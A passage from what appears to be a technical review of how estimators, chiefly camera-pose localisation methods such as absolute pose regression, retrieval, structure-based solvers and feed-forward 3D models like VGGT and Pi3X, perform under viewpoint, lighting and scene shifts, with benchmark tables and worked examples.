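The number of predicted links explains the pattern. The convolutional network predicted about 3 links at every temperature. Even if all 3 were correct, it would have missed 22 of the 25 true links, yet its accuracy would be 66.7% (44/66). The Transformer predicted 18 to 23 links, close to the density in its training data, but under strong shifts it put many in the wrong places. Placing 18 links at random would give an accuracy of 55.5% on average, so a model that places a realistic number of links at random scores lower than one that predicts very few.

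The imbalance between links and non-links contributes to this collapse. When Zhu and colleagues used graphs with 33 links, so that predicting no links scored only 50%, several networks predicted close to the true number of links over a wide range of temperatures, but their accuracy still fell as the temperature changed. Some of the loss at high temperature may be unavoidable, because heat weakens the effect of the links on the magnetisations.

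*TimeSynth* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting. Linear models' error in the timing of oscillations stayed nearly constant as conditions shifted, but only because it was already large without any shift.

A test needs at least one baseline that ignores the observation, such as one that always predicts the prior mean or the most common class. For camera pose, a stronger baseline is retrieval, which returns the known pose of the most similar training image. A learned estimator that cannot beat such a baseline has not shown that it generalises, even if its score barely changes under new conditions.

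### What to measure

For continuous states, the most common summary of the errors is their median. Another is the share of errors within a tolerance. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), a benchmark that includes estimating the orientation of objects, measures error as the angle of the single rotation that would turn the estimated orientation into the true one. It then counts the estimates with errors within 10 degrees and within 30 degrees.

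The choice of measure can decide which model wins. Imagine two networks that each locate 100 photographs:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 90 of 0.1 m, 10 of 50 m | 100 of 0.3 m |
| Median error | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Mean error | 5.09 m | 0.3 m |
| Within 0.25 m | 90% | 0% |
| Within 0.5 m | 90% | 100% |

Network A has the lower median error, but it would send a delivery robot to the wrong street one time in ten. Its median would be the same if those errors were 5 kilometres instead of 50 metres. Aliasing, where two places look identical, can cause such errors because the estimator may pick the wrong one. Changing the test protocol can reverse the ranking of camera models.

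Correlation, the PovertyMap score, has a different weakness, which is that it isn't affected by a constant offset or a change of scale in the predictions. When the gain doubled in the Gaussian example, the old estimator's error grew, yet its correlation with the true state rose from 0.89 to 0.97. Correlation is an adequate score for predictions used to rank villages by wealth, but not for predictions used to decide which villages fall below a poverty line.

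If an estimator also outputs its uncertainty, testers can measure its coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true state. A 95% interval should contain the true state in 95% of cases. An estimator can achieve this without using the observation, by always returning the central 95% of the prior, so a useful report also gives the width of the intervals.

Intervals can also have good average coverage but fail for one group. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied wealth estimates for 4,871 rural and 2,664 urban places, and found that intervals calibrated on only one group were too short and had low coverage. If intervals covered 95% of the rural places and 80% of the urban ones, overall coverage would still be about 90%.

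### Does accuracy in training conditions predict accuracy outside them?

Testing under new conditions would be less urgent if the model that performed best in training conditions also performed best in new ones. Miller and colleagues found that this is often the case. They trained more than 3,000 models, most of them image classifiers, and plotted each model's accuracy in training conditions against its accuracy under a shift. On suitably rescaled axes, the points usually lay close to a straight line. For 949 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CINIC-10, the line explained 99.1% of the variation. Longer training or more data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it.

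When models' accuracy in new conditions rises linearly with their accuracy in training conditions, the line predicts which model will do better, but locating the line requires labelled data from the new conditions. Accuracy usually fell in the new conditions, by amounts that varied between datasets. In one exception to the linear relation, models with 95% accuracy in training conditions ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the relation negative, so that models with higher accuracy in training conditions have lower accuracy in new ones.

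There is much less evidence for continuous states. Miller and colleagues included 39 networks that estimate pose from rendered images of household objects, and tested them under altered lighting and texture. A linear fit between the networks' scores under the original and altered conditions explained 97.5% of the variation. But the method stretches a score that runs from 0 to 1, so the result does not describe how large the errors were.

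*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* tested networks that estimated a merchant ship's power consumption from navigation and weather data, with different periods and wind speeds in the test set. Under standard training, error in training conditions did not predict error in the new ones, but a training method designed to keep predictions calibrated across subgroups restored the relation. The paper's proposed explanation is that a linear relation is typical of covariate shift and disappears when p(z|x) changes, as it normally does for hidden states. The pose result suggests that the relation can survive a change in the observation process, but one set of rendered objects and one ship dataset are too little evidence to establish how often it does.

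In the Gaussian example, the network that does better in training conditions can do worse in new ones. Suppose one network has learned the optimal formula, 0.8x, and a poorly trained one has learned 0.5x. Their mean squared errors are 0.20 and 0.31 in training conditions, but 0.52 and 0.06 when the sensor's gain is doubled. Anyone choosing between them by their error on the ordinary test set would pick the first network, whose error with the doubled gain is about eight times larger.

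## Can a network trained on one place locate a camera from new viewpoints?

A network trained to locate cameras in one street will mostly receive photographs taken from positions where no training photograph was taken. Even if the street, the camera and the light stay the same, the distribution of camera poses changes, which is a prior shift, and the new poses often lie outside the training support. Researchers can also compute the pose from geometry, so they can check how much of the network's error was avoidable.

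### Two ways to compute a pose

Absolute pose regression trains a network to turn a photograph directly into a pose in the scene's coordinate frame. PoseNet introduced the approach in 2015, and MapNet (2018) added training constraints based on how the camera moved between images. Sattler and colleagues divide all such networks into three stages. Convolutional layers first turn the photograph into feature maps, which record where various visual patterns appear. Further layers condense the maps into a list of n numbers, α₁ to αₙ, called the embedding. The last layer is linear, and computes the camera's position as

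ĉ = b + α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₙcₙ

The offset b and the base translations c₁ to cₙ are fixed after training. Only the weights α depend on the photograph. The orientation comes from a similar sum, and a base translation and its orientation part together form a base pose.

Structure-based localisation needs a 3D model of the scene. Software builds the model by matching points across the training photographs and triangulating them, and stores each 3D point with a description of its appearance. For a new photograph, the method matches image points to model points by appearance, then solves for the camera pose that would make the matched 3D points appear where they do in the photograph. Some matches are wrong, so the solver repeatedly computes a pose from a few randomly chosen matches and keeps the pose that agrees with the most matches.

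Suppose the model contains two corners of a window, 2 metres apart, and the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Seen straight on from 10 metres, the corners are 1,000 × 2/10 = 200 pixels apart. If they are 167 pixels apart in a new photograph, also taken straight on, the camera is about 12 metres away. The solver can calculate this distance even if every training photograph was taken from 10 metres, as long as the network still recognises the corners.

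### Why predictions stay near the training path

Imagine that all the training photographs were taken along a straight line, for example from a car. Let x measure distance along the line and y distance to the side, so that every training position is (x, 0). The network can fit these positions perfectly with b = (0, 0) and base translations of the form cⱼ = (λⱼ, 0). For any photograph, its prediction is then

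ĉ = (α₁λ₁ + … + αₙλₙ, 0)

which is on the line whatever the weights are. A camera at (10, 2) is therefore always misplaced by at least 2 metres. If the network also gets the distance along the line wrong by 1.5 metres, the error is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres. More photographs from the same line cannot reduce the 2 metres.

Sattler and colleagues acknowledge that the training problem has other admissible solutions. A network could also learn a sideways base translation, (0, 1). But its correct weight would be 0 in every training photograph, so the network would have no example of when the weight should be 2. A correct answer requires the right weights as well as the right base translations.

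MapNet and PoseNet, two networks trained on photographs taken along a line, failed to locate cameras away from that line. In one test, the training photographs were taken while riding up an escalator, and the test photographs while riding down in another lane, still facing upwards. In another, the photographer walked parallel to some building façades for training and stood a little farther back for testing. Most of MapNet's base translations, the learned vectors it combines to predict a position, lay along a line, and its predictions stayed on or near that line. PoseNet's base translations were more scattered, but it also placed every test photograph on the training line. Active Search, a structure-based method, worked well in both scenes.

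Training routes that turn and cross avoid the simplest version of the problem. In some parts of such scenes the networks generalised, for instance where the test route crossed the training route. Elsewhere they placed test cameras close to parts of the training route that looked similar. Active Search also sometimes failed, mainly when a photograph showed a wall that appeared in no training photograph.

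To test whether more data would help, Sattler and colleagues built a 3D model of a shop façade in Cambridge and rendered extra training images from a regular grid of positions. MapNet's median error fell from 1.07 metres with the original 203 training images to 0.33 metres with 9,412. PoseNet's error fell less, from 1.19 to 0.68 metres. Active Search reached 0.01 metres with the original 203.

The test images behind that last figure were also renderings, with no passers-by or changes in the light, which made the task easier. On real photographs of the same shop, the median error rose to 0.12 metres for Active Search and 1.49 metres for MapNet. The grid was also limited, because each new camera faced the same way as the nearest original one, so the extra images added new positions but no new directions.

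### Comparison with a retrieval baseline

A network that places each photograph near a similar training photograph is behaving like a search engine. The equation for ĉ makes the connection exact. For a new photograph I and a training photograph J of the same part of the scene,

ĉ(I) = ĉ(J) + Σⱼ [αⱼ(I) − αⱼ(J)]cⱼ

The network's answer is its answer for J plus a learned correction. A retrieval baseline returns J's known position without the correction.

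Sattler and colleagues used a retrieval method called DenseVLAD, which summarises each image as 4,096 numbers computed from handcrafted local features and compares images by these summaries. A variant blends the poses of several retrieved images using weights that add to 1. If the training cameras were all on a line, the blended position would be on that line too.

No published single-image regression method consistently beat these baselines. MapNet beat both at King's College, Cambridge, with a median error of 1.07 metres against 1.48 for the blended variant, but it did worse at the shop façade, with 1.49 metres against 0.90. On Street, the largest Cambridge scene, one version of PoseNet had a median error of 20.3 metres, while plain retrieval had 5.16.

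Two other tests should have favoured the networks. One used a building with bare walls and repeating structures, where handcrafted features have little detail to use. The blended baseline had a median error of 0.49 metres there, compared with 1.31 metres for the best regression network. In the other test, a car drove the same route in training and testing, so the viewpoints hardly changed. Versions of MapNet beat plain retrieval on a 1.1-kilometre loop but did much worse on a 9.6-kilometre route. New viewpoints are therefore only part of the difficulty, since these networks were also poor at storing a large scene in their weights.

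### Filling the gaps with synthetic views

Ng, Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression*, argued that the training photographs were the problem. In the Street scene, the training cameras faced four main directions, 90 degrees apart, with almost no views in between. Test cameras facing other directions were outside the training support, regardless of the scene's size.

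They first trained a network on the real test photographs, which would be cheating in a benchmark but tests whether the network can represent the scene at all. Its median error on Street was 0.89 metres. The error rose to 3.54 metres when they replaced those photographs with synthetic views from the same poses, made by warping the training images. The retrieval method they used had an error of 6.42 metres.

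In a real application, the test poses are unknown in advance, so the full method samples new poses at random around the training poses. It estimates the depth of each pixel in the training photographs and uses the depths to project the pixels into the new view. With large random shifts, the median error on Street was 3.85 metres, better than any retrieval baseline but over four times Active Search's 0.85 metres. With small shifts, the network's error at King's College was 0.24 metres, compared with 0.42 for Active Search. Ng and colleagues believed this was the first time a regression method had beaten Active Search on any Cambridge scene.

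Variety also mattered more than the number of images. In an indoor scene with 4,000 training photographs, the network's error was slightly lower when it trained on 400 of them plus one synthetic view for each (0.11 metres) than when it trained on all 4,000 alone (0.13 metres).

These results are good evidence that biased viewpoints caused much of the earlier failure. On Street, the method's error of 3.85 metres is close to the 3.54 metres obtained by rendering the exact test poses, so choosing better poses could reduce it only slightly. Most of the remaining difference from 0.89 metres probably comes from the quality of the synthetic images, which is a simulation gap.

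But this reply does not answer the criticism of absolute pose regression, because Ng and colleagues used relative pose regression, so their network only corrects the pose of a retrieved training photograph. Their synthetic views also depend on a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The network therefore learns from images made with geometric equations, even though it doesn't solve any when in use.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) later ran a similar test on absolute regression. Their paper, *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization*, describes RAP, a network trained partly on views rendered from a scene model made of many small coloured ellipsoids. The renderer can change the lighting as well as the pose. A second network learns to distinguish the features of real images from those of rendered ones, while RAP learns to make them indistinguishable. Adding new poses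 reduced the error on the shop façade from 103 to 75 centimetres, and varying the appearance as well reduced it to 60. Further changes to the network and its training brought it to 33.

The table gives median position errors in metres on real photographs of four Cambridge scenes. GLACE, a scene coordinate network, predicts the 3D location of each image point, and a geometric solver then computes the camera pose.

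| Method | How it finds the pose | King's College | Old Hospital | Shop Façade | St Mary's Church | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseVLAD, blended | retrieval | 1.48 | 2.68 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| MapNet | absolute regression | 1.07 | 1.94 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 1.63 |
| Ng and colleagues, large shifts | retrieval and relative regression | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| RAP | absolute regression | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
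| Active Search | 3D model and solver | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| GLACE | scene coordinates and solver | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

MapNet's average error is almost the same as the retrieval baseline's. RAP's was about two thirds lower, but still almost five times that of GLACE. An earlier absolute regressor, LENS, reported a lower average than RAP, 0.39 metres, although Li and colleagues note that its code is not public and it may have included post-processing.

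Li and colleagues also tested how RAP's accuracy changes with the size of a gap in its training data. On the shop façade, they removed every real and synthetic view within a certain distance and angle of the test cameras. With a gap of 20 centimetres and 1 degree, the median error was 32 centimetres, about the same as with no gap. The error rose to 40 centimetres with a gap of 30 centimetres and 1.5 degrees, and to 49 centimetres with a gap of 80 centimetres and 2.5 degrees. The network therefore interpolates, but its accuracy starts to fall at gaps that are small compared with the width of a street.

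In a basilica scene from the 2019 study, RAP placed cameras accurately in two regions that contained no training photographs. It had also trained on synthetic views, made by shifting the camera by distances on the scale of 3.5 metres and rotating it by angles on the scale of 60 degrees. When Li and colleagues reduced the rotations so that the synthetic views barely overlapped the test views, the errors became large. Synthetic views seem to help by widening the range of training views, but the network still needs training views similar to the ones it is tested on.

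### Night, snow and leaves

So far only the camera's pose has changed. Long-term localisation benchmarks measure the effect of observation shifts, such as nightfall or snow, by building a map under one condition and testing under others. Toft, Sattler and colleagues (2017) assembled three such benchmarks in *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions*. Standard reconstruction software could not match night photographs to daytime ones well enough to provide the true poses, so the researchers marked 10 to 30 matching points by hand in each Aachen night image.

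The table shows the percentage of photographs located to within 5 metres and 10 degrees.

| Map | Test photographs | Active Search | DenseVLAD retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aachen, by day | day | 96.6 | 22.8 |
| Aachen, by day | night | 43.9 | 14.3 |
| Oxford, overcast autumn | snow | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Oxford, overcast autumn | night | 3.4 | 19.9 |
| Pittsburgh, bare trees | bare trees | 66.7 | 91.3 |
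| Pittsburgh, bare trees | trees in leaf | 35.9 | 82.3 |

Snow made little difference in Oxford, where most images show building façades. In Pittsburgh, leaves changed both the appearance and the shape of the scene, and the number of images Active Search located successfully fell by nearly half. The Oxford night images were taken with a long exposure from a moving car, so they were blurred as well as dark.

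Retrieval did badly in Aachen, where people took photographs from many viewpoints, but worked well in the other two cities, where a car followed the same road each time. A summary of the whole image can remain useful after changes that make it impossible to match individual points, but it gives only a rough location. With the trees in leaf, the retrieval method DenseVLAD placed 13.2% of the photographs within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees, compared with 28.8% for Active Search, which matches individual points. Toft and colleagues also tried PoseNet, but left it out of the comparison because its results were not competitive.

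The night failures came mostly from recognising points rather than from the solver. Even when Toft and colleagues supplied the correct daytime photographs to match against, a method using handcrafted features located only 72.4% of the Aachen night images to within 5 metres. Features from a neural network raised this to 84.7%.

Learned features have since made night-time localisation in Aachen far more reliable. *Robust Scene Coordinate Regression via Geometrically-Consistent Global Descriptors* (Nguyen, Fontan and colleagues, 2025) lists results at the much stricter limit of 25 centimetres and 2 degrees. Active Search, which uses handcrafted features, located 85.3% of the day images and 39.8% of the night images. The structure-based method hLoc, which uses learned features and a learned matcher, located 89.6% of the day images and 86.7% of the night images. hLoc still solves for the pose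 geometrically, and uses learning to recognise the same point under different light.

The best evidence on absolute regression at night is a small test by Li and colleagues, with 246 daytime training images and 13 night images from Aachen. Varying the lighting of the synthetic views taught RAP roughly which way a camera faced at night, reducing its median rotation error from 76 to 14 degrees. Its position error only fell from 134 to 130, in the reconstruction's arbitrary length units. Two scene coordinate networks did even worse, so adding a geometric solver doesn't help when the network gives it the wrong 3D points.

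### One-scene regression in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Video Understanding* (2026) still describes absolute regression as often less accurate than matching-based methods and possibly similar to retrieval, unless training covers the viewpoints densely or includes strong prior knowledge of the scene. RAP's results fit that description.

Recent comparisons often leave out absolute pose regression. Nguyen and colleagues compare 13 methods on Aachen, none of them an absolute pose regressor. *MultiLoc* (Dang and Li, 2026) also includes none among its baselines on five Cambridge scenes. The most accurate method in that comparison, which matches images to a 3D map, had an average error of 0.08 metres. Dang and Li's own relative-pose network, which had not trained on any of these scenes, averaged 0.29 metres. Li and colleagues' figures for RAP, an absolute pose regressor, average 0.68 metres on the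 same scenes.

Absolute regression is attractive in practice because it needs only one pass through a network and does not have to store a large map. Other networks trained on a single scene now save much of that storage too. The scene coordinate network of Nguyen and colleagues takes up 53 megabytes for Aachen, compared with 7.82 gigabytes for hLoc, and located 72.4% of the night images within the strict limit. A hybrid called marepo also replaces the solver. One network, trained for the scene, predicts 3D coordinates, and a second, shared between scenes, turns them into a pose. Dang and Li describe its accuracy as competitive with structure-based methods.

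A regressor can also supply a first guess for a geometric method to refine. Li and colleagues rendered the scene from the predicted pose, matched the rendering to the photograph, and solved for a corrected pose. This reduced RAP's average error on the four Cambridge scenes from 56 to 12 centimetres, the same as GLACE's. The same correction reduced the average error of DFNet, an older regressor, from 119 to 14 centimetres. RAP's initial error was less than half of DFNet's, but its corrected error was only 2 centimetres lower.

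## Do models trained on many scenes locate cameras more reliably?

A network trained on one scene needs retraining for every new building. Relative pose networks and feed-forward 3D models avoid this by training on many scenes and taking reference photographs as a second input. The references show the same place from known poses and are usually chosen for their similarity to the new photograph. The hidden state is then the camera's pose relative to the references instead of its pose in one fixed coordinate frame. A new building is no longer automatically outside the training support, but unusual distances or angles between the cameras still can be.

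### How these models find a pose

A relative pose regressor takes a new photograph and one reference photograph, and estimates the rotation and direction from one camera to the other. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network, *Reloc3r*, on about eight million image pairs. Two photographs alone cannot determine the distance between the cameras, because the images would look the same if everything, including that distance, were twice as large. Reloc3r therefore combines its estimates from several references. Two references at known positions each give a direction towards the new camera, and the camera is where the two lines cross.

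Feed-forward 3D models such as VGGT, Pi3X, Depth Anything 3 and MapAnything predict the poses of all the cameras at once. Aligning these predictions with the known reference poses also sets the scale. If two reference cameras are 2 metres apart and the model places them 0.5 units apart, one unit is 4 metres. A new camera placed 0.75 units from a reference camera is then 3 metres from it. Pi3X, Depth Anything 3 and MapAnything can also take the known reference poses as an input (pose conditioning).

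### Accuracy in unfamiliar scenes

Reloc3r did well on two standard datasets that it was not trained on. *GeLoc3r* (Li, Lee and Fan, 2025) reports that Reloc3r's median errors averaged 4 centimetres and 1.02 degrees on 7-Scenes, a set of small indoor scenes. On the four Cambridge scenes compared in the previous section, Reloc3r's average position error was 0.38 metres, against 0.83 metres for the best earlier method that had not trained on those scenes. Reloc3r was also more accurate there than RAP, which trains a separate network for each scene and averaged 0.56 metres.

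Some errors were much larger than these medians. Reloc3r's median error in Great Court, a fifth Cambridge scene, was 1.22 metres, but on one test sequence there its mean error was about 5 metres and its largest was over 120 metres.

*A Scene Is Worth a Thousand Features* (Barroso-Laguna, Cavallari and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model called FastForward and tests it and Reloc3r on three more datasets. FastForward takes a random sample of image features from the reference photographs, each labelled with its camera's position and viewing direction. It predicts 3D coordinates for the new photograph in one pass, and a geometric solver then computes the pose. The table shows the percentage of photographs located to within 10 centimetres and 10 degrees. ACE, like GLACE, is a scene coordinate network.

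| Method | Training for each scene | Wayspots | Indoor6 | RIO10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 5 minutes | 51.9 | 57.5 | 11.0 |
| GLACE | 25 minutes | 52.4 | 86.3 | 22.8 |
| Feature matching and a solver | none | 46.5 | 80.9 | 25.5 |
| Reloc3r | none | 37.1 | 57.4 | 21.4 |
| MASt3R | none | not tested | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| FastForward | none | 51.4 | 91.5 | 40.6 |

In RIO10, people had moved or replaced furniture between recordings, which is an observation shift. FastForward and MASt3R, which predicts 3D points and matches for pairs of images, located far more of the RIO10 photographs than the networks trained on each scene. Reloc3r did not, so training on many scenes does not guarantee that a model can handle such changes. Reloc3r also depends heavily on good references. Its score on Wayspots fell from 37.1% to 19.7% when Barroso-Laguna and colleagues stopped using retrieval to choose them.

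A new scene can also be an unfamiliar size. MASt3R's median rotation error on Cambridge averaged 0.7 degrees, but its median position error averaged 3.90 metres. Barroso-Laguna and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the Cambridge scenes, which exceeds anything in MASt3R's training data. FastForward avoids the problem by dividing all reference positions by the largest offset among them before passing them to the network, then multiplying the predicted coordinates by the same number. Its position error averaged 0.27 metres. Feature matching with a solver, which also needs no training for each scene, did better, averaging 0.18 metres.

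### Comparing learned models with geometry

*What Do Learned 3D Models Add to Localization from Posed References?* (2026), by Kim, Kang and colleagues, compares learned 3D models with a geometric method that can use the same references. It tests eight models and variants: VGGT, Depth Anything 3, MASt3R, Reloc3r, and both Pi3X and MapAnything with and without pose conditioning. The geometric method works like structure-based localisation, except that it triangulates 3D points afresh from the references instead of storing a 3D model. It still uses a trained network to match features.

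The five test sets were 12-Scenes and 7-Scenes (both indoor), Cambridge, and two floors of Gangnam Station in Seoul, labelled B1 and B2. A pose counted as correct if it was within 5 centimetres and 5 degrees of the true pose on 12-Scenes and 7-Scenes, or within 25 centimetres and 2 degrees on the other sets. The table shows VGGT's percentage of correct poses minus that of geometric estimation, so a positive number means VGGT did better.

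| Matcher and number of references | 12-Scenes | 7-Scenes | Cambridge | Station B2 | Station B1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperPoint and LightGlue, two | +25.4 | +7.3 | −26.6 | +15.8 | +33.3 |
| LoMa (newer), two | +9.0 | −1.5 | −27.3 | −5.8 | −0.7 |
| LoMa, four | −5.6 | −0.9 | −30.8 | −12.1 | −11.8 |

VGGT is the same model in every row, but whether it beats geometry depends on the matcher and the number of references. VGGT appears better almost everywhere except Cambridge with the older matcher and two references, while geometry appears better on all five sets with the newer matcher and four references. The result also depends on the learned model. With LoMa and two references, pose-conditioned Pi3X was 12.5 points ahead of geometry on 12-Scenes and 9.2 on B1.

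A third choice is whether to test each method alone or as part of a system. Kim and colleagues built a gate that keeps the geometric pose when its estimated uncertainty is small enough, so a system that uses VGGT and one that uses geometry can differ only on the photographs the gate rejects. With two references, this reduced VGGT's deficit on Cambridge from 27.3 points to 1.1, while its lead on 12-Scenes hardly changed, at 8.5 points. Using a better geometric solver for the rejected photographs cut that lead to 2.4 points. Most of the Cambridge gap disappeared because the gate rejected only 23% of the photographs, and both systems returned the same pose for the rest. This comparison can help someone decide whether to add VGGT to an existing system, but it doesn't measure VGGT's accuracy.

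Adding one reference often improved accuracy more than adding a learned model. On Cambridge and B1, geometric estimation with three references was significantly more accurate than every model with two references, and it was not significantly worse on any set. On 12-Scenes, matching the extra reference took 26 milliseconds and solving for the pose took 32, compared with 120 for one pass through VGGT.

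When learned models and geometry used the same three references, the result depended on the scene. Pose-conditioned Pi3X located 97.4% of the 12-Scenes photographs, slightly more than geometry's 95.9%, but only 52.6% on Cambridge, where geometry located 61.7%. In the station, the advantage of three-reference geometry over two-reference models disappeared or reversed when the tolerance was 1 metre or more. Learned models therefore seem better at estimating a camera's approximate position than at locating it to within a few centimetres.

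### Which part of the pose benefits from learning?

Kim and colleagues also split the pose into parts and replaced them separately. If reference A is at position c_A, the new camera's position is

c = c_A + λd

where d is the direction from A to the new camera and λ is the distance. Matches with A determine the rotation and d, while λ requires a second reference.

Taking only the distance λ from a learned model, and the rotation and direction from geometry, improved accuracy on 12-Scenes for seven of the eight models. The gain was 3.0 to 5.0 points for the five models analysed most closely. The reverse swap, which took rotation and direction from the learned model and distance from geometry, reduced accuracy on both station floors by 1.6 to 3.4 points for each of these five.

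The experiment used pairs of references chosen to be far apart, which makes matching harder. When the researchers used the two highest-ranked retrieved photographs instead, none of the five models they tested gave a significant gain, so the result does not show that learned distances are generally better. With the spread-out pairs, VGGT helped most when few matches supported the geometric distance, improving accuracy on those photographs by 8.4 points. A learned distance appears to be a useful substitute when there are few matches, though those photographs may also have differed in other ways.

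### References from other places

Retrieval sometimes returns references from the wrong place, and stations have many corridors that look alike. With five references per photograph, all eight models were 14 to 38 points less accurate in the station than a geometric procedure that added references only when needed. Among the one-third of photographs with the most scattered references, the learned models located at most 1%, while the geometric procedure located 38% on B1 and 29% on B2.

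Much of this loss came from the alignment after inference. A standard alignment uses every reference, so a camera the model misplaced distorts the scale and position of all the others. Kim and colleagues tried a more robust version that aligns to each pair of references in turn, keeps the pair that most other references agree with, and refits using only the references that agree. This brought Pi3X and MapAnything, both without pose conditioning, to within 3.3 points of the geometric procedure.

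To find out where the remaining errors arose, they started with three references within 10 metres of the new camera and added two from at least 50 metres away. They aligned the predictions using only the three nearby references, so any remaining loss of accuracy had to arise before the alignment. The table shows the percentage of photographs located.

| Method | B1, near three | B1, two far added | B2, near three | B2, two far added |
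|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric estimation | 78.6 | 78.5 | 85.7 | 84.7 |
| MapAnything | 79.7 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| VGGT | 73.6 | 72.1 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| Pi3X | 80.9 | 76.7 | 88.1 | 86.2 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 74.4 | 39.3 | 83.2 | 55.5 |
| Pi3X, pose-conditioned | 83.7 | 5.2 | 89.2 | 8.5 |
| MapAnything, pose-conditioned | 67.6 | 1.9 | 75.2 | 1.6 |

Pi3X, VGGT and MapAnything still placed the new camera correctly relative to the nearby references. The far images made Depth Anything 3's predictions themselves worse, so no alignment could correct them. The pose-conditioned models failed almost completely, even though the extra poses they received were correct.

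Part of the reason is that Pi3X divides all reference positions by their mean distance from the first camera. If two other references are 5 metres from the first, that mean is 5 metres. Adding two references 100 metres away raises it to 52.5 metres, which shrinks the nearby distances to about a tenth. On B2, hiding the far poses but leaving them in the mean restored accuracy only to 32.1%, while also removing them from the mean restored it to 85.8%. FastForward divides by the largest offset, so a single distant reference would shrink its nearby distances in the same way, although Kim and colleagues did not test this.

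Irrelevant images also harm 3D reconstruction when no reference poses are available. In *Emergent Outlier View Rejection in Visual Geometry Grounded Transformers*, Han, Hong and colleagues (2025) mixed 30 photographs of a landmark with 10, 30 or 50 from other scenes. VGGT's camera position error rose from 0.31 with 10 irrelevant images to 0.38 with 50, in the dataset's own length units. On a set of casual recordings, the error doubled from 0.08 to 0.16.

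VGGT's internal features nevertheless distinguished the distractors, most clearly in the last layer. Han and colleagues compared each image's last-layer features with those of a chosen image, discarded images below a fixed similarity threshold, and ran VGGT again on the rest. This kept the error on the landmarks between 0.26 and 0.27 at every noise level. Filtering by features was less effective for Pi3, the predecessor of Pi3X. With 50 distractors, it reduced the error from 0.57 to 0.46, while filtering by attention weights reduced it to 0.32. Both models contained information about which images belonged together, but did not use it well enough to prevent distractors from increasing the error.

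### Widening the range of viewpoints

Even if every image shows the right building, the cameras can be too far apart for models to locate them reliably. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Wider Views Fail*. They used Google Earth Studio to produce images from a camera circling a building, and always gave the models ten images, spread over an arc of 30 to 360 degrees. Wider arcs therefore put more distance between neighbouring cameras, which were about 5 degrees apart on a 45-degree arc and about 20 degrees apart on a 180-degree arc.

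The table shows F-scores, in percent, for reconstructions of a building in Toronto (Scene I) and the Transamerica Pyramid (Scene II). The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the reconstructed surface that lies close to a reference surface, and recall is the share of the reference surface that lies close to the reconstruction.

| Scene and model | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 360° |
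|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, VGGT | 82.3 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 10.0 | 23.7 |
| I, Pi3X | 84.4 | 52.9 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 14.9 |
| I, VGGT-Ω | 84.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 82.3 | 86.1 |
| II, VGGT | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.5 | 19.6 | 9.4 |
| II, Pi3X | 75.3 | 81.5 | 69.2 | 26.3 | 15.3 |
| II, VGGT-Ω | 76.7 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 94.7 |

On wide arcs, VGGT and Pi3X produced several displaced copies of the same building because they did not match views from far apart on the arc to one object. Individual façades could still look right. VGGT-Ω, a newer version of VGGT, reconstructed a single building at every span.

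The reference surface was a VGGT-Ω reconstruction made from 70 images. This cannot explain VGGT's sharp drop in score on wide arcs, because VGGT scored 82.3% against the same reference when the arc was narrow. But it may well inflate VGGT-Ω's score, since any mistake the model makes consistently would appear in both the reconstruction and the reference. The test is therefore evidence that VGGT-Ω reconstructs a coherent building from wide views, but not that the reconstruction is accurate. The test also covers only two scenes, and it cannot show whether the failure comes from the angle between cameras or the overlap between their images, since widening the arc changes both.

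### Photographs with nothing in common

In the extreme case, two photographs don't overlap at all, such as two taken in different directions from the same square. Feature matching cannot work because the images share no points. In *Emergent Extreme-View Geometry in 3D Foundation Models*, Zhang, Tung and colleagues (2025) collected 476 scenes that existing 3D models had not trained on and tested how well the models could estimate the rotation between such pairs.

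VGGT, which was trained mainly on overlapping images, had a median rotation error of 31.6 degrees when the cameras were close together and 46.7 degrees when they were farther apart. These errors are too large for most uses, but the estimates still contain some information. VGGT's error rose to 92.9 degrees on non-overlapping pairs from Cambridge. The proposed explanation is that its training data included many photographs of landmarks, whereas the Cambridge images come from a camera moving forward along a street.

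The researchers then adjusted about 80,000 of VGGT's roughly one billion parameters, using some 65,000 image pairs and a loss based only on rotation. The median error on the new scenes fell to 12.7 degrees for close cameras and 14.5 for more distant ones. Two other models also improved greatly on the Cambridge pairs, with Pi3's error falling from 45.2 to 12.0 degrees, even though all the new training pairs showed landmarks. Such a small adjustment is unlikely to have taught the models 3D geometry from scratch, so they had probably already learned most of what they needed.

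The direction of movement between cameras was much harder to infer than the rotation. VGGT's median error in estimating this direction fell only from 37.3 to 35.8 degrees, and training on full poses instead of rotations gave similar results.

### Do the models compute geometry or rely on learned priors?

Geometry holds for every scene, whereas a learned prior about what buildings usually look like may fail in an unusual place. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, looked inside VGGT, Depth Anything 3 and the older DUSt3R for a basic rule of two-view geometry. If x₁ and x₂ are the image positions of one 3D point in two photographs, then

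x₂ᵀ F x₁ = 0

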